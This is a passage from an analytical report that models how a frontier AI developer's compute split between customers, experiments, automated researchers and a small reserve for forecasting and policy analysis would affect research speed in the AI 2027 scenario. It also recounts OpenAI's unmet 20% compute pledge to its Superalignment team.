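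Protecting customers' share of compute early in 2027 would also slow OpenBrain's research more. Keeping that share at 30% in the first quarter would take 10 percentage points from other uses. If they all came from experiments, the experiment share would fall from 14% to 4%, and research would be 24% slower using the median poll answer, 31% slower using Forethought's main equations and 47% slower using its simpler form (calculated here). In practice, the company would probably take some of those chips from training or synthetic data, which have much larger shares then.

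The company could spread the cut in the last quarter too. If training, synthetic data and experiments all shrank by the same proportion, experiments would keep about 27% of the compute. Research would then slow by only 5% on the median poll answer and 12% on Forethought's simpler form (calculated here). But the company would also train its next model with fewer chips and less data, an effect that none of these exponents includes.

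### If experiments already took a third in 2024

Dean raises the experiment share almost ninefold, from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. But if trials and unreleased models count as experiments, OpenAI may already have used a third or more of its compute for experiments in 2024, which would remove nearly all of the increase.

The ninefold rise in experiments' share of compute would, on its own, make research 1.6 times as fast with the median poll exponent, 1.9 times with Forethought's main equations, 2.4 times with Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure and 3 times with Forethought's simpler form. A company that had already raised the share to a third before the intelligence explosion would gain only a 1% to 2% speedup from going to 35%. These speedups are this report's own calculations.

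If experiments started at a third of compute, or about 83,000 H100e, experiment compute still rises 63-fold by the end of 2027, compared with 525-fold on Dean's figures. With an exponent of 0.3, that growth would make research 3.5 times as fast instead of 6.5 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find (calculated here).

The multipliers in AI 2027 don't include this speed-up, though, so removing it doesn't lower them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier compares a company with AI to the same company without it, using the same compute. They list growth in training and experiment compute among the things they didn't have time to model. Dean's shift towards experiments should therefore add to the published speeds, and a smaller shift should add less.

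The higher starting point also makes the 2027 chip shortage look worse. For each hour of human-speed thinking, an AI researcher in early 2027 would have about a six-hundredth of the experiment compute that an OpenAI employee had in 2024, rather than the seventieth that Dean's figures imply (calculated here). Human researchers would then have made 2024's progress with far more experiments per idea than Dean assumes, and the extra thinking in his scenario would have to make up for a much larger gap.

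### If AI researchers get 15% of the chips

Raising research automation from 6% to 15% gives OpenBrain two and a half times as many chips for running AI researchers. At the speeds Dean forecasts, it could run 750,000 copies instead of 300,000 in the first quarter of 2027, and 1.5 million instead of 600,000 in the last quarter. In that last quarter, AI researchers would get about 37% of the chips used for researchers and experiments combined, which is almost exactly the best split under Forethought's simpler form.

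The effect on progress depends on when OpenBrain does this, because the experiment budget that loses the 9 points is small early in the year and large at the end. The table assumes that the extra chips run more copies, not faster ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's row uses their estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make progress 3 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.32 on the number of researchers. All the results are this report's own calculations.

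| Basis | First quarter of 2027 (experiments fall from 14% to 5%) | Last quarter of 2027 (experiments fall from 35% to 26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's main equations | 3% slower | 20% faster |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates | 11% slower | 19% faster |
| Forethought's simpler form | 21% slower | 13% faster |
| Complements, with a ρ of −0.2 and 900 times today's thinking | 50% slower | 7% slower |
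| Experiments alone set the pace | 64% slower | 26% slower |

Dean stops at 6% on the grounds that a higher share would leave too little compute for experiments. That looks right for the start of 2027, but by the end of the year it holds only if thinking and experiments are complements. Even then, with a ρ of −0.2, a share of 15% would reduce OpenBrain's speed by only 7%.

Making each copy faster may be a better use of the extra chips than adding copies. If OpenBrain instead kept 600,000 copies in the last quarter and made each one two and a half times as fast, research would be 36% faster under Forethought's simpler form (calculated here), since a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Each copy would have to write over 1,000 tokens a second, close to the fastest case Dean works out, and he warns that delays between chips become a problem beyond that.

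OpenBrain could also keep the experiment share unchanged and take the 9 points from customers. This would make research 32% faster under either version of Forethought's equations but leave customers with 4% of the compute (calculated here).

### Larger uncertainties

Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up from automating research at 2 to 32 times, a range of four doublings. If customers keep 30% of compute, the pace falls by about a fifth of a doubling using the median poll answer and by half a doubling using Forethought's simpler form. It falls by a whole doubling only if experiments alone set the pace, and that is still only a quarter of their range.

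The returns to research matter even more. Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, well to either side of the tipping point of 1. After ten doublings of software, and ignoring any ceiling, each further doubling would take about 23 times as long as the first if r were 0.4, and less than a quarter as long if r were 3.6. The two cases differ in speed about a hundredfold (calculated here). In their equations, the compute shares don't affect r. If thinking and experiments are complements, the shares do affect r, but only slightly. With a ρ of −0.2 and 900 times today's thinking, cutting the share for experiments from 35% to 18% lowers r from 0.49 to 0.44 (calculated here).

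Kokotajlo and Lifland are just as uncertain. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Four professional forecasters at FutureSearch estimated that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take 0.55 years, about three months longer than the 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Keeping customers' share of compute at 30% over the same stage would add only about six weeks under Forethought's simpler form, and would add three months or more only if experiments alone determined the pace of progress (calculated here).

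Growth in the total supply of chips can also make up for a smaller share. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year. At that rate, an 18% share for experiments provides as many chips after six and a half months as a 35% share does today, whichever exponent is right. His table for 2027 shows slower growth, about 2.8 times a year, which lengthens the wait to eight months. At 2.6 times, the annual growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the wait would be a little over eight months (all calculated here).

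This is reassuring in a slow scenario but almost useless in a fast one. At 50 times the normal pace, software would make about 27 years of ordinary progress in six and a half months. A company that expected AI 2027's timetable to come true would have good reason to take chips away from serving customers, because new chips would arrive too late.

### How the AI Futures Model treats the same choice

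The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, replaced the timelines and takeoff models behind AI 2027. The earlier timelines model counted only labour as an input to software progress. The new one also counts experiment compute, and it separates the chips that run experiments from those that run AI coders.

The model first combines human programmers with AI coders, whose number depends on the compute for running them. It assumes that different coding tasks can replace each other only a little, so the tasks that AI does badly hold back the rest. It then combines this coding labour with experiment compute:

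X = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, C is experiment compute, L is coding labour and w is the weight on compute. The two exponents allow for diminishing returns to each input, and the default ρ is about −0.155, inside the range Davidson thinks most likely. The model then multiplies X by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste speeds up research without using chips, so a shortage of experiment compute doesn't cap progress.

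As coding labour becomes abundant, research speed comes to depend on experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65. Cutting the experiment share from 35% to 18% to protect compute for customers would then slow research by up to 35% (calculated here). The other exponents all imply a smaller slowdown, except in the extreme case where experiments alone determine research speed.

The model gives training, experiments and automated coders each a fixed percentage of the company's compute. Its developers considered having the company allocate chips optimally instead, but they expected this to affect the results less than other improvements, and they had trouble deciding what "optimal" should mean. For example, if the goal is to have the most capable model at the end of the year, the best plan is to use every chip for experiments and then switch them all to training at some date.

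One of the developers suggested a simpler check, calculating how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs AI coders. In a well-balanced budget the answer is 1, and he guessed that the model's budget would fail this check. Dean's budget fails too. In the last quarter of 2027, one of OpenBrain's chips for running researchers is worth 3.5 experiment chips under Forethought's simpler form and almost 6 under its main equations (calculated here). But research automation is such a small part of the budget that fully correcting the imbalance would speed up research by only 13% to 23%.

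With Lifland's median values, the AI Futures Project's new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, where its old one predicted January 2027. The project attributes about one year of the five-year difference to counting experiment compute as an input, about one to slower growth in compute and staff, about two to a weaker boost from AI systems that have not yet automated coding, and the rest to new estimates of other parameters. Experiment compute therefore matters a good deal before AI automates research, since counting it makes the forecast about a year later, a much longer delay than any that serving customers causes in the takeoff.

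Once coding is automated, the model's results depend most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027's older model each took about 30% less time.

Other parameters can also stretch the period from automated coding to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. One is how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research, which the Slack poll also asked about. Its value can change the forecast far more than any of the budgets tested here. Another parameter is how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, for which the team's 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times the current pace.

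Lifland puts the probability of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, against the model's 26%, and within three years at 60%, against 43%. One of his reasons for expecting a faster takeoff is that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments, an option the model doesn't include.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's forward by a similar amount. In August 2026 the project shortened its timelines slightly again and reported that it felt somewhat more confident, after improving its model and evidence.

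## Whether any split leaves room for forecasting and policy analysis

Moving several percentage points of compute between customers and experiments changes the scenarios' timetables by weeks or months. Forecasting and policy analysis would need much less compute. They involve running AI systems that estimate what is likely to happen, trace the consequences of a decision and brief the people making it. A thousandth of the leading company's chips could do an enormous amount of this work and, on most assumptions, would set the company's research back by a day or two a year. It is less clear whether a company in a race would give up even that many chips.

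*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why people might want forecasting and policy analysis done during an acceleration rather than after it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they illustrate the pace by speeding up the last hundred years tenfold. In this version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People don't speed up along with technology, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think humanity can leave all of these decisions to superintelligent AI, because some will have to be made before it exists. They want AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice to be in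 wide use by the time the explosion is under way.

### The missing budget line

Dean's six categories for early 2027 add up to 100 percent, and none is for forecasting or policy analysis, so the compute for these would have to come from a category meant for something else. Research automation could naturally include forecasts of which experiments will prove useful, but not a briefing for a minister. The alignment share could cover forecasts of when models will gain dangerous abilities. External deployment covers anything a paying customer asks for, including policy analysis.

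Forethought's model, by Davidson and Houlden, has no place for forecasting or policy analysis. In its equations, an AI system that spends the day on arms control does nothing to improve software, so that day is lost research. The model also has no term for what good advice might be worth to the company or anyone else.

### What a thousandth of the chips could do

OpenBrain has 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, so a thousandth is 7,000. Dean runs 300,000 copies of the company's best model on 6% of the chips, and a sixtieth of that allocation would run 5,000 copies. At 230 tokens a second each, they would write about 100 billion tokens a day:

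5,000 copies × 230 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

A thousandth of OpenBrain's compute spending for the quarter is $20 million, or about $220,000 a day and $2.20 per million tokens. If the chips reached only 30% of their rated bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's tests, output would fall to about 30 billion tokens a day and the cost would rise to over $7 per million (all calculated here).

Anthropic reportedly runs about 30,000 agents at once for its own staff, six times as many as this reserve would. The median OpenAI researcher used $600 of inference a day in August 2026, so $220,000 would cover around 370 such researchers (calculated here). The true number would be higher, because the $600 is measured at customer prices and the $220,000 at cost.

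The number of forecasts or reports depends on how much reasoning each one takes. The token counts below are assumptions, and the other columns follow from them. The scenario study is based on Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), which describes a system that would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main actors, and then analyse patterns across the runs.

| Product | Tokens written (assumed) | Output per day | Chip cost of each |
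|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1 million | 100,000 | $2.20 |
| One long policy report | 50 million | 2,000 | $110 |
| One scenario study of 300 runs | 300 million | 330 | $670 |

These assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If every product took 100 times as many tokens, the reserve would still produce 1,000 forecasts or 20 long reports a day, more than senior officials have time to read.

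But Forethought imagines mass use, with people looking up forecasts as easily as they now search the web. If 10 million people each asked for one forecast a day, and each forecast took a million tokens, they would need 100 times the reserve, or half of all the compute OpenBrain gives its customers (this report's calculation). At that scale, forecasting would have to compete with other consumer products for compute.

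Better forecasting tools would also take some training compute. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, then testing forecasting methods on questions about later events. At 30% utilisation, 7,000 H100e would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter, roughly four-fifths of the training compute that Dean's figures imply for GPT-4 (calculated here). The reserve could train one model on that scale every few months, but not while also running 5,000 analysts.

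### What it would cost the developer

What the developer loses depends on which use the chips come from. The table assumes that all 7,000 H100e come from a single line of OpenBrain's compute budget for early 2027. The research slowdowns use Forethought's exponents, and the revenue figure uses the $78,000 a year that Dean's forecasts imply for each H100e serving customers in 2027. All the results are this report's own calculations.

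| Source of the chips | Size of the line (H100e) | Share taken | Cost to OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 420,000 | 1.7% | Research 0.5% slower, about two days a year |
| Research experiments | 980,000 | 0.7% | Research 0.2% to 0.4% slower, about one day a year |
| Alignment | 99,000 | 7% | One in every 14 chips for safety work |
| External deployment | 1.4 million | 0.5% | About $550 million of revenue a year |

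The alignment chips are also counted in other budget lines. Taking the whole reserve from them would do the most damage for its size, and it would make two kinds of safety work compete for chips while leaving the other 98.6% of the company's compute untouched.

A company would more likely take the chips from both AI researchers and experiments. If it takes 1% from each, progress slows by 0.6% under Forethought's main equations, a delay of a little over two days in a year. The version of the model behind the 15-fold speed-up gives 0.8%, or about three days. In early 2027, 1% of the compute for AI researchers and experiments is 14,000 H100e, so losing the 7,000 would cause half the delay.

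The debate over whether thinking can replace experiments barely affects this result. In the formula with a ceiling, 1% less of both inputs means 1% less research input, whatever the value of ρ. Even with no penalty for parallel work, the company would lose less than four days a year for each 1% (calculated here). Substitution matters only if all the chips come from either experiments or the AI researchers. If experiments alone set the pace of research, the company would lose 2.6 days a year by taking the 7,000 chips from experiments and no time by taking them from the AI researchers.

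A much larger reserve of 1% of OpenBrain's total compute, or 70,000 H100e, would slow progress by 3% to 4% if all of it came from researchers and experiments in early 2027. That is a loss of 11 to 15 days a year (calculated here), about the time software would take to double once at the pace Forethought expects just after a company automates its research.

These figures leave out several things a company in a race would care about, including feedback through money. A company that falls behind might lose customers and investors, and then have fewer chips the next year. The two days do include the feedback from better software to faster research, because delays don't compound in Forethought's model.

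Delays also matter more as research speeds up. At 50 times the normal pace, which OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, a two-day delay loses more than three months of ordinary progress. A developer months ahead of its rival could easily spare two days, but one only a few days ahead couldn't. If both set aside the same share of compute for forecasting and policy analysis, neither would gain on the other, though each would need some way to check that the other had done it.

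### The case that even a small share disappears

Some argue that forecasting and policy analysis would lose their share of the compute budget even if it were only a thousandth. When every chip is busy, an AI system writing a policy report uses chips that another could use to look for a better algorithm, so the company weighs one against the other. As research speeds up, the report becomes steadily less worthwhile by comparison.

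Dean's multipliers can be used to estimate how the loss grows as research speeds up. Suppose the reserve always comes from research automation and always slows research by 0.5%. In the first quarter of 2027, when research runs at 4 times its normal pace, the company loses about half an hour of ordinary progress for each day of the reserve. It loses six hours a day in the third quarter, at 50 times the normal pace, and ten days a day in the last quarter, at Dean's 2,000 times. Over the same period the reserve's output rises less than fourfold, to about 370 billion tokens a day (all calculated here). Good advice presumably becomes more valuable too, since each day's decisions matter more, but that value goes largely to people outside the company, while the company loses the research progress.

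Research can also use far more inference than it does now. In his essay for Forethought, Tillman gives 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of the compute a company might use on one highly important result. At 10% utilisation, that much compute would occupy the 7,000 H100e for more than two weeks (calculated here).

Competition for chips is already severe. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says OpenAI's top two priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its users, and that the company won't have enough compute for even those two. Work further down the list, with no revenue or senior executive behind it, would be unlikely to get much.

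Analysts outside the company may not get the best models either. A government that relied on buying access from OpenBrain would spend the first half of 2027 trying to understand the company with older models than its own staff had. The people running the AI race also set the compute budget, so an outside group that wanted a reserved share would have to persuade them to keep it at every revision.

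### OpenAI's promise of 20%

One attempt to reserve compute for work other than products and capabilities failed within a year. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, the company disbanded the team of about 25 after both of its leaders resigned.

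*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work of the team that was promised the compute. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement supports their main point.

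According to one source, there was no agreed way to calculate the promised share. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise was also worded as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that meant chips already in use, and the company's compute then grew 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects for a leading developer, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving alignment about 6% of its compute in mid-2024 and 0.5% in mid-2026 (calculated here).

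The team also depended on Sutskever's influence to get chips. He voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back, and none of the remaining team members had enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems then got worse, though another said the team had faced them from the start.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share of compute at 1% to 2%. That estimate is second-hand, but it is close to the 1.25% of OpenAI's compute that Dean's budget gives alignment in 2024.

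This is strong evidence against relying on a voluntary percentage. The 20% had a public announcement, a co-founder in charge and a direct connection to the company's products, and forecasting for the public would have none of these. But even if only 1% of the company's compute was left for the team, that is ten times the reserve considered here. The team's ambitions needed far more than it got, while forecasting and policy analysis could do a great deal with a tenth of what was left.

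### Replies to the crowding-out argument

Analysts may not need the developer's chips or its best model. Forethought wrote in early 2026 that AI forecasting systems were already comparable to strong human forecasters, and that the technology was good enough for a basic version of each tool Forethought described. Developers and governments elsewhere own most of the world's chips. In Dean's forecast, the world has 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, and 7,000 is less than 0.02% of them. Renting 7,000 at $2 an hour each would cost about $120 million a year (calculated here), which a large government or a major foundation could afford. Each chip could also run many more copies of an open model such as Kimi K2.6, which is about a tenth of the size that Dean assumes for Agent-2.

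An older model could handle routine forecasting questions but would do worse on the ones that matter most. Forethought notes that in some of the most important questions, past frequencies help least and new reasoning matters most. What OpenBrain's unreleased model will do next month is one such question, and an older model would lack both the reasoning ability and the inside information needed to answer it.

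Customers can also buy forecasting and policy analysis, which would use 0.5% of the compute that OpenBrain gives to external deployment in early 2027. At the company's average revenue per chip, the price would be about $15 per million tokens, roughly seven times the cost of the chips (calculated here). Under the earlier assumptions, a long report would cost $750 and a scenario study $4,500, which is cheap by consultants' standards. The company would lose nothing by selling this analysis, so the crowding-out argument doesn't apply to buyers who can pay the going rate. Brockman's second priority, an AI that solves hard problems, would include this work.

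Developers also need forecasts themselves, because they order chips a year or more ahead, choose which experiments to run and have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Under Forethought's equations, correcting the imbalance in Dean's budget would speed up research by 13% to 23% in the last quarter of 2027. If analysis by AI systems found that improvement, the gain would be more than 25 times as large as a 0.5% slowdown (calculated here). OpenBrain therefore has a selfish reason to run many forecasters, and the committee that votes on slowing down in October 2027 would too.

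But a company would make forecasts for its own benefit. It could keep them secret, and it would have little reason to study questions whose answers might lead a government to restrain it. This reply shows that forecasting will get compute, but not that legislators and the public will see any of the results.

Governments could also change the company's incentives. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that could pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move resources away from that research. It could use the compute and staff to run models for users and build new applications instead. This wouldn't guarantee any resources for policy analysis, but the company would give up less by providing them.

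### What Forethought proposes

Forethought's researchers have thought about this use of AI more than most, though not in the papers that model the explosion. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) recommend speeding up applications that would help people survive the arrival of advanced AI, including forecasting and systems that check facts, help rivals negotiate, verify treaties and automate safety research. They argue that the market will eventually build most of these, but with gaps and delays. During fast progress, a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

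To advance tools for forecasting and policy analysis, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would work on compute, data, the software built around models, and barriers such as poor interfaces. Today, changing a company's research priorities means hiring and reorganising people. They expect that once AI does the research, it will be as easy as shifting compute spending, so the few people who control the budget will have much finer control over the direction of progress. They want supporters of these tools to win over company leaders and governments before that happens. They don't propose reserving a percentage of compute, and the OpenAI episode suggests that leaders' support can disappear quickly.

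Besides the search-like forecasting service and the scenario simulator, the 2026 design sketches describe automated open-source intelligence, in which AI systems analyse public records and news to explain what an organisation is probably doing and why. Forethought says such tools may need large inference budgets, so it expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through news articles that draw on the analysis.

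Forethought also warns that if more inference keeps improving foresight, the richest actors could use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. An AI developer with millions of chips would be the richest of all. A modest public reserve might then matter less for the quality of its forecasts than for narrowing the gap between what the developer knows and what its regulators know.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses compute most fully. It argues that the lack of people building tools that help people find out what is true is now the main limit on those tools, whereas two years earlier it was the quality of the underlying models. Forethought expects compute to become a limit as AI takes over the building, because automated development needs chips for AI researchers, experiments and perhaps specialised training. Whoever spends enough will be able to build strong tools quickly,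 so Forethought wants frontier companies, major philanthropic funders and governments to take an interest early. Groups with less money but better incentives could instead test other people's tools, which would probably cost less than building their own.

The calculation above covers only running the tools and, at most, training a small model for them. If developing a good forecaster took a research programme with thousands of AI researchers, development might use many times as much compute as answering questions.

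Chips also help some of this work more than the rest. Forecasting is the easy case, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right, and developers can train systems on the results. Forethought thinks investors are probably already interested in forecasting. Conceptual research is much harder, since people can mistake a satisfying argument for a correct one, and training on their approval may produce persuasive systems rather than truthful ones. Policy analysis falls between the two. Developers can later score a forecast of a law's effects, but not a judgement about which effects matter. Another 7,000 H100e might add very little to those judgements.

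### Room under each view

The compute budget in AI 2027 is large enough for plenty of forecasting and policy analysis, but OpenBrain gives that work little priority. The chips for it would probably come from the share that serves customers, which is falling anyway, and governments would be among the customers competing for what remains. Governments could still buy large amounts of analysis done by older or smaller models. The best model would do such analysis mainly inside OpenBrain and for the company's own purposes, unless the officials on its oversight committee demanded a share.

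Forethought assumes a fixed pool of compute with no chips serving customers, so any compute used for forecasting or policy analysis has to come from research. Each 1% of the pool diverted this way delays research by only two or three days a year, and someone who shares Forethought's worries about an explosion might even welcome the delay. The developer would lose a little of its lead if its rivals didn't do the same, so forecasting and policy analysis will get compute only if the developer or a government decides they should.

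If experiments are the bottleneck, AI thinking is abundant, and copies that would otherwise be waiting for test results could do the analysis with almost no loss to research. But the company could instead stop running those copies and give their chips to experiments. Analysis would then have to be worth more than the extra experiments, though it would set research back by at most the 2.6 days a year calculated above. Of the three views that put research first, this one leaves the most room for analysis, provided some chips are better suited to running models than to experiments, as OpenBrain's custom inference chips would be.

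If paying customers keep a large share of compute, forecasting and policy analysis need no special protection, because they are among the things those customers buy. Other customers, mainly free users and those on cheap plans, would get less compute as a result. Governments, banks and large companies could do the most analysis. People who can't pay $15 per million tokens would depend on a funder, or on an open model running on rented chips.
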